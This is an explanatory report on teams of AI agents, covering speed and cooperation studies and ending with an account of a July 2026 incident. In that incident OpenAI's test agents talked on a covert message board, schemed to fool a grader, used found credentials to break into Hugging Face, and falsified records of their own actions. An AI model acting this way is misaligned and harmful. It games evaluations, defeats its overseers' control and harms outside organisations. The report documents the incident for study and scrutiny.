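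Teams had a smaller lead over separate agents in longer runs. With up to 72 hours, the best of two teams of four scored 0.922 with Opus 4.6 and 0.910 with Sonnet 4.6, against 0.893 and 0.891 for the best of 12 separate agents. Both teams scored lower than the best three-hour team, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small number of long trials. The record of 0.945 is the best of 20 attempts, so it may be well above what a typical team would reach. The comparison with separate agents still holds, because those agents had more tries and were also judged only on their best one.

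The second case was a program for recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. It had to be right at least 99.4% of the time and take up as few bytes as possible. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours. Working as a team, they got the program down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four separate agents reached 3,160. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, but it was an existing open-source program that Park and colleagues had repackaged for the comparison, so nobody had tested a human team on the same task with the same deadline.

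Here the team also used work that a lone agent would probably have abandoned. One agent had a promising design of 1,993 bytes when another had already reached 1,970. The first agent combined its design with the part of the other's that turned image features into digit scores, and got to 1,959. The second agent adopted the combination and saved the last two bytes by reordering some of the data.

### Why sharing breakthroughs saves time

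Park and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. Suppose a task has five stages, and one agent needs 10 hours on average to find the breakthrough that completes each stage. The times follow an exponential distribution, so an agent that has searched for 10 hours is no closer to success than one that has just started. A single agent working alone needs 5 × 10 = 50 hours on average to finish the task.

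If four agents search at once and share each breakthrough immediately, the first succeeds after 10 / 4 = 2.5 hours on average, and then all four start on the next stage. The whole task takes 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 hours.

If the four agents work separately, each has to get through all five stages itself, and the fastest needs about 29 hours on average. An agent that is lucky at the first stage will often be unlucky at the third, and nobody else can use its early lead. A team that shares its results can use whichever agent is luckiest at each stage. In symbols, if X<sub>ij</sub> is the time that agent i needs for stage j, then

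T<sub>separate</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> X<sub>ij</sub> and T<sub>team</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> min<sub>i</sub> X<sub>ij</sub>.

The first is the shortest total time of any single agent. The second is the sum of the shortest times for each stage, so it can never be larger than the first.

With only one stage, the two formulas give the same answer. If one agent takes 50 hours on average to find a single breakthrough, four agents will take 12.5 hours on average, whether or not they communicate. The model therefore predicts that communication helps most on long tasks with many intermediate steps. This fits the results from the games, where the teams' lead was largest at the final levels.

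It also assumes that agents can share a breakthrough without spending time or effort, recognize it as a breakthrough, and keep searching in different directions afterwards. If the four agents work in pairs and both agents in each pair run the same search, the task takes 25 hours, hardly better than the 29 hours it takes without communication. If all four follow the same idea, it takes 50 hours, which is slower than not communicating at all.

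### When nobody can tell whether the work is improving

The games, the packing task and the compression task all gave agents a reliable sign of progress. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, often does not. The official tests run only after the agents have stopped, and the checks available before that may be incomplete. In a task to set up a mailing list, for example, the agents could check that people could subscribe, but the official test also checks that announcements arrive and that people can unsubscribe.

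On these tasks, one Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded 52.5% of the time, a team of two 60.7%, and two agents working separately 62.4%. The gap between the pairs amounts to one or two tasks, and Park and colleagues ran only two trials with the team, so it could easily be chance. The scoring also favoured the separate agents, because they succeeded if either was right, whereas the team had to submit one result. Without the official test, a user would have to choose between the two answers and might choose the wrong one. The result shows that the team had no clear advantage here, but it doesn't show that communication did harm.

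*Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when agents work on long tasks. The researchers ran six common team designs and a single agent, all using Sonnet 4.6, on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks and had another model judge every step. The teams went off track two to five times as often as the single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried. Between 4% and 30% of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them. Newly assigned agents also made more tool errors in their first two steps, up to 2.3 times as many as later on, because they lacked background.

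The same study, however, found a reason to keep trying teams. A single agent's history filled up with material it no longer needed, and the share relevant to the current step fell from 33% early in a run to 14% later. Shen and colleagues then built a design in which every agent keeps the original request in view and receives only the results its own part depends on. It outperformed the single agents and teams they compared it with, so some of the failures came from how earlier designers had organised their teams.

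### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison of team designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, each with a single agent and four kinds of team. One kind had an orchestrator, one had equal agents that debated, one combined these two designs, and one had agents that worked separately.

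Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent scored 34.9%, and a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 81%. The work divides easily because several agents can search different sources at once. The single agent went through sources one at a time and didn't search widely enough.

PlanCraft, in which agents make objects in a simulated version of the game Minecraft, was at the other extreme. A single agent scored 56.8%, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes only a moment and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

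The other tasks fell in between. On a web-search benchmark, debating agents improved on a single agent by 9%, while on software repairs every kind of team did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams start to do harm once a single agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because the remaining room for improvement is too small to outweigh the overhead of coordination. This could also explain the Terminal-Bench result, since a single agent had already reached 52.5% in Park and colleagues' trials.

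There are three reasons not to apply these figures too widely. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025. In the design with separate agents, a program joined their answers together without choosing the best, so its poor score of 17.0% does not measure best@k. Most importantly, Kim and colleagues kept the total computation equal, which left each member of a team with fewer rounds of work than the single agent. Park and colleagues' team also lost when its members had to share one agent's allowance of computation. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to. Splitting a small allowance is harmful unless the task divides well, while adding agents that each have a full allowance can help even when the task does not.

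Later work suggests that teams need not lose at planning. *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026) reports that a better-organised team beat a single agent using the same model on several kinds of task, including the Minecraft planning at which every team in Kim and colleagues' study had lost. In this design, an agent can use another agent's result only after a reviewer has accepted it. Extra computation may account for some of the gain.

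Many tasks can be only partly divided among agents, because a choice that suits one part may spoil another. Ilin and Richtárik (2026) studied this problem in *Local Work, Global Progress*, using robots that share a floor. Three agents running a small open model from OpenAI each planned routes for three robots. After every round, a checking program reported which robots would collide and accepted only changes that improved the whole plan. The team found routes without collisions in every run, and its plans were better than those of one agent that controlled all the robots. When the program did not report collisions between different agents' robots, the same team rarely avoided such collisions.

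Their mathematical guarantee does not cover problems in which no agent on the team can improve anything alone because several parts have to change together. For example, two programs may exchange data in a format that programmers can change only by editing both at once. A team that accepts only separate improvements would get stuck, while a single agent could edit both.

### A search in which the agents chose where to look

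Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents because they can examine different files without waiting for each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test on 15 open-source projects. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview received identical instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which ones were new and valid. The team found 266 flaws while writing 27 million tokens. The usual method, in which separate agents each search an assigned place, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

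That makes the team about three times as efficient per token, but the separate agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw found. The comparison doesn't show whether separate agents would also have found hundreds of flaws if they could have searched anywhere for as long as the team did.

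Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The separate agents found nine that the much larger team missed, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both methods. Anthropic expects teams to outperform separate agents in future, because the agents in the team built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. A similar team using a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws, which suggests that the choice of model mattered at least as much as using a team.

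### How much faster a larger team is

Park and colleagues tested no team larger than five, and they accept that the returns may shrink beyond that size. Results for larger teams suggest that they do. Understanding AI reports that in tests described in the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

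This is good evidence that the extra 90 agents mainly added speed. It does not show that one agent would have caught up with ten, so it is compatible with what Park and colleagues found in teams of three to five.

The best size may also be quite small. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used when they built web applications together. Each agent used fewer tokens as teams grew to about eight, because new members took on some of the work. In larger teams each agent used more, presumably because it had to keep up with more of the other agents. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the result, so a team of 20 might still produce a better application while using more tokens.

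Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which illustrates diminishing returns in practice. The table compares the speed and total labour of larger teams with those of one agent.

| Agents | Speed if λ = 0.5 | Labour if λ = 0.5 | Speed if λ = 0.7 | Labour if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times | 3 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
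| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |

A hundred agents would finish a job that takes one agent 1,000 hours in 40 to 100 hours, or 10 to 25 times faster. They would work 4,000 to 10,000 hours in total, so the user would pay 4 to 10 times as much. Whether the speed is worth the extra cost depends on how urgent the job is.

A single value of λ is unlikely to fit every task or team size. In the five-stage example it is 1, because four agents finish four times as fast as one. In a larger version of Ilin and Richtárik's robot task, six agents were typically about twice as fast as one, so λ was about 0.39 and the team used about three times the labour. The Opus 5.5 result suggests that λ can fall as a team grows. However, companies have only recently begun to train agents to work together, and Understanding AI expects that λ could rise. It could already be higher than Ord's range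 for AI research, which consists of long projects whose progress researchers can check along the way.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest team so far is the group of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says they all ran at the same time and solved it within a few days. Even if the proof is correct, the result can't show that the problem needed 10,000 agents, or a team at all, because there was no run with fewer agents to compare it with.

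Testing a team of 1,000 agents would show whether the team's size mattered, but OpenAI had not done this because of the cost. Testing 10,000 agents that worked separately would show whether communication mattered, and running one agent for months or years would show whether the team achieved more than speed. Understanding AI suggests that when Noam Brown gave most of the credit to the model, he may have meant that one copy of it would probably have found the proof eventually.

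Ord's range gives a rough idea of how long "eventually" might be. If 10,000 agents took three days, one agent would take between 300 days and five years, and 1,000 agents would take 10 to 15 days. These figures are only illustrative, since Ord studied a different model and 10,000 agents may not scale the way much smaller numbers do. They also assume that one agent could finish at all, which nobody knows.

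Accounts of how an idea arose have the same weakness. Park and colleagues mention that Claude agents improved an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, using a key idea that came out of an exchange between two of them. The exchange may well have mattered, but one success cannot show whether a single agent would have had the same idea soon after.

### When speed amounts to capability

When a task has a deadline, a faster team can do something that a single agent cannot. Suppose the five-stage task is to repair an online shop's payment system within 20 hours. Four agents that share their breakthroughs are only four times as fast as a single agent on average, but they will finish in time in 90% of cases, compared with 5% for the single agent. If the four agents work separately, at least one will finish in time in 19% of cases.

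The difference grows with the length of the task. With ten stages and 40 hours, the team succeeds in 96% of cases and the separate agents in 3%, although the stages are no harder and the time allowed for each is the same. Park and colleagues prove that, in their model, adding stages brings the team's chance of success closer to certainty and the separate agents' chance closer to zero, as long as the deadline is longer than the team's average time and shorter than a single agent's.

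Most agents have some such limit even if nobody is waiting for the result. They may run out of actions, money or room in the context window. A user who says that one agent would eventually succeed is assuming that it can work as well in its thousandth hour as in its first, and Shen and colleagues' finding about cluttered histories gives reason to doubt that.

The packing results are the clearest evidence that a team can add more than speed. The 20 short team runs used 180 agent-hours in total and reached a best score of 0.945. The 12 long solo runs with the same model had up to 864 agent-hours, but their best score was only 0.891. The extra time should have closed the gap if single agents were just slower, but they had stopped improving, at least within 72 hours. In the compression task, where lower is better, the separate agents also levelled off well above the team's result.

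In other cases, a team is only faster. Teams of 10 and 30 agents, for example, caught up with a team of 100. If a single agent is still improving and the finishing time doesn't matter, a user can save money by running fewer agents for longer. A better model may also remove the need for a team, as happened with the games that Sonnet 4.6 could not solve alone. Until then, a team may be the only way to get the result.

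## How far AI agents cooperate as human teams do

A team of AI agents can get good results without cooperating as people do. For example, agents that share breakthroughs but do nothing else for each other can still beat separate agents at packing shapes. Human teammates also share a goal, know who does what, adjust to each other, help those who are struggling and warn the others when a plan fails. Researchers have looked for this kind of cooperation mostly in games and puzzles, where they can control what each agent knows.

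### Three agents and five bombs

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) tested language models that had not been trained for teamwork. The study had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Three agents, called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie, played a text game with five rooms and five bombs. To defuse a bomb, they had to make up to three coloured cuts in the right order, and each agent had cutters for only two of the three colours. An agent saw only the room it was in and learned what the others had done only if they told it.

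In a bomb-defusal game, agents running GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored 43 of 90 points on average, little better than the 38 scored by agents moving at random. Agents running GPT-4 defused every bomb but needed 28 of the 30 rounds allowed. When the researchers had the GPT-4 agents keep written notes of what they believed about the rooms and bombs, the agents finished in 12 rounds. Programs trained only on this game, for 45 million steps, took 11 rounds, and a central planner with complete information took 6.

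Alpha began to direct the others, though nobody had appointed a leader. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, Alpha announced that it was inspecting a bomb and told Bravo to go to Room 3 and Charlie to Room 5. Bravo complied and suggested that Alpha try its red cutters. Li and colleagues also saw agents share information, resolve conflicts and help each other, and they think the models learned these skills from their training text. They ran each arrangement only three times and identified the behaviour by reading transcripts, so one cannot tell from the experiment how often agents behave this way.

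Teammates also need to know what the others know. After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether a given teammate knew the result. GPT-4 agents with notes answered 80% of these questions correctly, and 69% of the harder ones about what a teammate believed about them. The agents had the most trouble with false announcements, where they often worked out only part of the answer. For example, Alpha once told the others that it was moving to Room 8, which it could not reach. Charlie might then have assumed that Alpha had seen the room, or might have noticed that Alpha was still somewhere else.

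### What went wrong in early teams

Some early teams failed in almost comical ways. Mint describes two agents in a Saudi experiment that kept cheerfully saying goodbye to each other. One remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, but they still could not stop.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with six experts to examine seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 kinds of failure, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), and sorted them into three groups: faults in how developers designed the system, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Only the second group is a failure of cooperation in the ordinary sense. Muddled job descriptions and a lack of quality control would also hurt a human team, however willing its members were.

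The systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the rate of each kind of failure is a poor guide to how today's agents perform. The kinds themselves have dated less. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a newer list, limited to communication, and allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. It covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it helps a developer diagnose a failed team but does not show how often teams fail.

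### Training agents to work together

The agents in the bomb game had learned about teamwork only from text. Noam Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, agents attempt many tasks and receive a score, and the training makes them more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores. If the score depends on the joint result, an agent can learn to send a message that saves a teammate an hour, even though the message doesn't help with its own part of the work.

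Understanding AI reports that messages from peer agents disrupted earlier models, and that Brown credited the improvement since then mainly to more general and powerful models. Brown did not say what else OpenAI had changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from training for cooperation.

When a team of ten agents succeeds, the joint score does not show which agents helped and which got in the way. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, described a way around this problem in its 2026 technical report on the model Kimi K2.5. It trained only the orchestrator and left the helpers unchanged. Early in training, the orchestrator received extra reward for starting helpers, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. It also received extra reward when helpers completed their assignments, which discouraged it from starting helpers with nothing useful to do. Moonshot then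 phased out both rewards until only the quality of the final result counted. It also measured the time for each stage by the slowest helper, so the orchestrator gained nothing by giving one helper most of the work.

This method teaches an agent to delegate, but its helpers do not learn to help or warn each other. The resulting team resembles a good manager with temporary staff. OpenAI's approach, as Brown describes it, comes closer to training agents to work as colleagues.

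### Sharing a goal and dividing the work

Agents given a common goal in a prompt may not keep working towards it. In an informal trial, researchers from the start-up investor Y Combinator and the company Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the game Minecraft. The agents ran GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that zombies killed many of them on the first night, and that the agents then abandoned many of their ambitious plans and settled for cautious survival. The agents also spent time on procedure, with four taking 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" to apply one piece of bone meal to one block of wheat.

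Those agents tried to establish who did what, but they lacked a sense of when it mattered. Two agents fertilising the same wheat, for example, would have wasted almost nothing. The developers said this felt similar to what they had seen in coding agents. However, the evidence comes from a single colony, with no human players or smaller team for comparison, and "a thriving civilisation" is a vague goal that gives agents little to measure their progress against.

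Agents in another virtual world divided the work among themselves without being assigned roles. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes an experiment of that name by Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which identical agents find materials, build devices and write the programs that control them. Soha, a Vietnamese news site, reports that 200 agents had to make their surroundings more resistant to drought, pollution and storms. Some came to roam widely and experiment, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and maintain them. Individual agents switched roles as needs changed.

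The agents also built on each other's work. One made a device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another copied the program from the device itself, raised the threshold to 0.50 and put the modified program into a new device to compare the two.

To find out how much this depended on communication, the researchers created worlds with different rules. In the strictest shared world, agents could not exchange messages or copy each other's programs, and noticed only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material. For comparison, 100 agents worked in 100 separate worlds. The researchers then removed the agents and let disasters strike what the agents had built. The strictest shared world scored 0.0446 on average, about 25% more than the 0.0356 for the best results picked from the separate worlds.

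The score added up how well all the machines kept working, so it may favour a world where many agents have built things that complement each other. Agents searching alone remained competitive at finding the single best device, according to Envisioning. The researchers described the result as a "bounded form of swarm advantage", as quoted by Stephen Downes, a specialist in online learning.

SwarmWorld is good evidence that agents can divide work usefully without a manager, but weaker evidence of teamwork. An agent that maintains a machine because it is there need not know who built it or care whether the builder succeeds. In Cohen and Levesque's terms, the agents in the strict world resemble traffic more than a convoy, although they also maintain machines that others built.

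### Giving way to the member who knows best

Adjusting to other members is harder when they disagree. Yilun Du, a computer scientist then at MIT, told Mint that in early experiments, when one of two agents was right about a problem and the other was wrong, they were more likely than not to agree on the right answer. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, set teams the harder task of doing as well as their best member.

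The researchers borrowed exercises that psychologists use with people. In one, a team has crash-landed on the Moon and has to rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. Four agents discussed the ranking for four rounds, and a majority vote decided it. The researchers gave one agent the reasoning of NASA's specialists. They measured error by adding up how many places each item was from its position in NASA's ranking.

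The teams' error was 79% greater than the expert's, so if the expert's ranking was off by 20 places in total, the team's was off by about 36. Telling the teams who the expert was did not help; their error was then 82% greater. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use on the sunlit side of the Moon, where spacesuits control the temperature anyway. A teammate praised the argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

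Teams did better when their members deferred to the expert and worse when they looked for a compromise. The researchers compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that larger teams fell further behind the expert. They suspect that developers have trained models to be too agreeable, but they did not test this. The tendency to compromise also helped teams withstand sabotage. Their results hardly suffered when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the others.

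In earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams, unlike these agents, usually match their expert once they know who it is. The comparison is indirect, because no people took part in the new experiments, and the agents in these exercises ran small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Moreover, in one exercise, where each agent knew something different about one of four candidates in a student election, naming the experts cut the gap from 66% to 17%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

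Stronger models did better on ordinary test questions. Pappu and colleagues put different models in one team and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Perfect choice of expert for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
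| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues emphasise that teams fell short of their experts by up to 41%. That figure compares teams that had not been told who the expert was with a perfect choice of expert for every question, which no user could make in advance. These teams did clearly worse than the best single model only in mathematics. Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, though the margin in mathematics was too small to mean much. The agents could therefore make some use of expertise when told who had it, but real teams rarely have that help because the best model varies from question to question.

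### When everyone sees a different piece

Often no member of a team is the expert, and the members have to combine partial information to find the answer. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), at Harvard and NTT Research, studied this in *Flag Game*. They showed each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag, and the agents then exchanged guesses about the country in pairs. A piece might identify the flag, reveal almost nothing or suggest the wrong country. For instance, a patch of white and red fits both France and Peru.

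For agents running GPT-4o, average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents and then fell. In one game with the French flag, a group of 4 did not have enough evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

Simple probabilities explain much of this. Suppose one piece in five proves that the flag is France's and one in twenty points firmly to Peru. If a fraction a of the pieces is of a given kind, the chance that none of N agents has one is

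(1 − a)<sup>N</sup>.

In a group of 4, there is a 41% chance that no agent has proof of the right answer, so the group may agree on a guess that happened to spread. In a group of 16, that chance is only 3%, and there is a 44% chance that no agent has misleading evidence. In a group of 64, there is a 96% chance that at least one agent has misleading evidence. The group splits because agents with firm evidence on either side rarely change their minds, and each side keeps persuading some of the undecided. The fall in average accuracy also depends on which way undecided agents lean when the two sides are about equally strong.

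The ideal team size depends on the pieces, the model and the way agents communicate, so sixteen is not ideal for teams in general. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results directly to swarms in use. They consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, because a divided group still contains members who can correct the others. Agreement on a wrong answer became rarer as groups grew.

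Instructions also made a large difference. When all eight agents could see each other's guesses, better guidance on how to treat those guesses raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. In groups that talked in pairs, pushing agents too hard to rely on each other spread mistakes. People in meetings also have to weigh their own evidence against the group's opinion, but developers can change how agents do this by rewriting a paragraph of instructions.

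### Help and warnings

The Minecraft developers saw one agent help others when a software fault stopped players from breaking blocks. They had set ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents against ten agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents found the cause and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. This suggests that how readily agents help each other depends on the model as well as the design of the team. But this trial was also informal, and a single incident cannot establish that one company's agents cooperate better.

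A warning helps only if other members act on it. Pavlova and Tanaka tested how far one agent's knowledge spreads by replacing its piece of the flag with one that identified the country. In one game with eight agents, this raised the share of correct final answers from 25% to 100%, and the average improvement across ten such games was 40%. Informed agents had less influence in groups of 128. When 16 agents got better pieces, the same proportion as one in eight, the improvement was only about 17%.

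Some agents also gave up correct beliefs under pressure. When an agent's piece of the flag could belong to only one country, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 stuck with that country no matter how many messages named another. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, abandoned the right answer more often as such messages accumulated. An agent like this, used as a lookout, might withdraw a true warning once enough teammates disagreed.

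*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar problems in teams that estimated probabilities. In one case, peer criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a fixed order, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. No agent had to be dishonest or uncooperative for the team to miss the warning. These are individual cases, but they match the Flag Game and the discussions about the Moon.

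### How agents differ from human colleagues

Copies of one model share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right than agreement between people would be. Mixing models helps, and in the Flag Game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did best. The two models named the right country about equally often when working alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted the piece of the flag it had seen, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag could not contain that piece. A developer who wants variety has to add it by choosing different models or giving the agents different information.

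Copies of an agent are also cheap to add. A manager who wants another engineer has to find, hire and train one, which discourages letting a team grow too large. A developer can add fifty agents by changing a number, and pays only for the computation they use. Expertise was diluted in Pappu and colleagues' larger teams, and groups split in the Flag Game, which suggests that some agent teams will grow well past their best size because adding agents is so easy.

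People who work together for years learn whose judgement to trust on which subject. An agent usually starts a task with no memory of its teammates, and its knowledge of them disappears with its context window unless something records it. This may be one reason why naming an expert did so little on the Moon task, although nobody has tested it. Agents can still leave lasting work behind. *TerraLingua*, which describes a simulation of agents with limited lifespans, reports that they created objects and texts that outlived them and influenced later agents. A shared record of which agent had been right in the past could in principle serve some of the purposes of a reputation.

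People usually have something to lose when their team fails. In the Minecraft colony, death carried little penalty, so an agent that failed to warn the others about zombies lost little. Training can penalise failure with a lower score, but the penalty changes how later versions of the model behave. An agent already at work has no job, savings or reputation to lose, so any concern it shows for its teammates has to come from its training and instructions.

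## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other during a cybersecurity test, formed an organisation and attacked Hugging Face. In most experiments with agent teams, by contrast, people put the agents together and tell them to cooperate. OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

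### From 8 to 13 July

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own sealed environment, and let some of them run for days. It had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so the attack did not require an unusually large model.

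OpenAI had already seen its agents communicate without permission. In May, an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and more notes followed. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents that were using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity caused an outage. OpenAI replaced the affected system, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet realise that the agents' messages mattered.

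A new board appeared late on 8 July. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent had already proposed a way to work out the answer to any task in the test, and another later confirmed that it worked.

The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject any answer that an agent had found in an unintended way. So they set out to fool the scorer rather than simply submit these answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score with the answers they already had.

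On 9 July, about ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same impossible task arrived. It had far more computation left, so PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes. The second agent became the main coordinator of the work on fooling the scorer and assigned jobs to many other agents.

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and shared them on the board. The agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent extracted data from one of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed this, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon they became able to run their own programs on the company's servers and began to spread through its systems. About 60% of the traffic on the board was now about the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually also downloaded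 four private collections of code.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, and by then its agents had compromised more of its own infrastructure.

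About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own side, so the evidence that an attack took place does not rest on OpenAI's records alone.

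### How the agents divided the work

While it was active, the main coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

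The earlier coordinator was influential, but most assignments came from elsewhere, and it did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents did, including the one that first ran a program on the company's servers, and they assigned agents to separate "lanes" of the attack. The earlier coordinator sent a few agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test, and seems to have stopped pursuing this when they found none. The overall arrangement was looser than an orchestrator with its workers, because nobody had appointed the leaders and agents could move between projects.

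Most of the agents' messages and files were discussion. Wijk and colleagues sorted them by their typical wording and found that about half shared information or ideas, a quarter asked questions or made requests, and only 5% dealt explicitly with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to pause. The 5% figure is probably too low, because an agent could also phrase an assignment as a request.

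The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off an activity. An "owner" was responsible for a particular item. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner did not answer. Another member had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. This agent looked up what another had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

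The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence for consent. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents then began to sign important messages so that others could verify who had sent them, although one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

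New habits spread unevenly. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently without knowing about the first. Other agents started to use this one, and an agent that inspected a later mailbox set up its own.

Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and sometimes succeeded. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

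### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of this research required experiments that could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, an agent could learn certain things about the scorer only by submitting its work. It expected to be shut down after that, so only the other agents could use what it learned.

On 9 July, one agent volunteered for a test that might crash it permanently. It announced the test and never reported back, and the other agents warned everybody not to repeat it. The coordinator later appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take such risks. One recruit tried to postpone its experiment by two hours. A recruiter asked it to honour its commitment, saying that it had nothing to lose and that the result could "save hundreds". The recruit appears to have agreed, but Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran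 the experiment.

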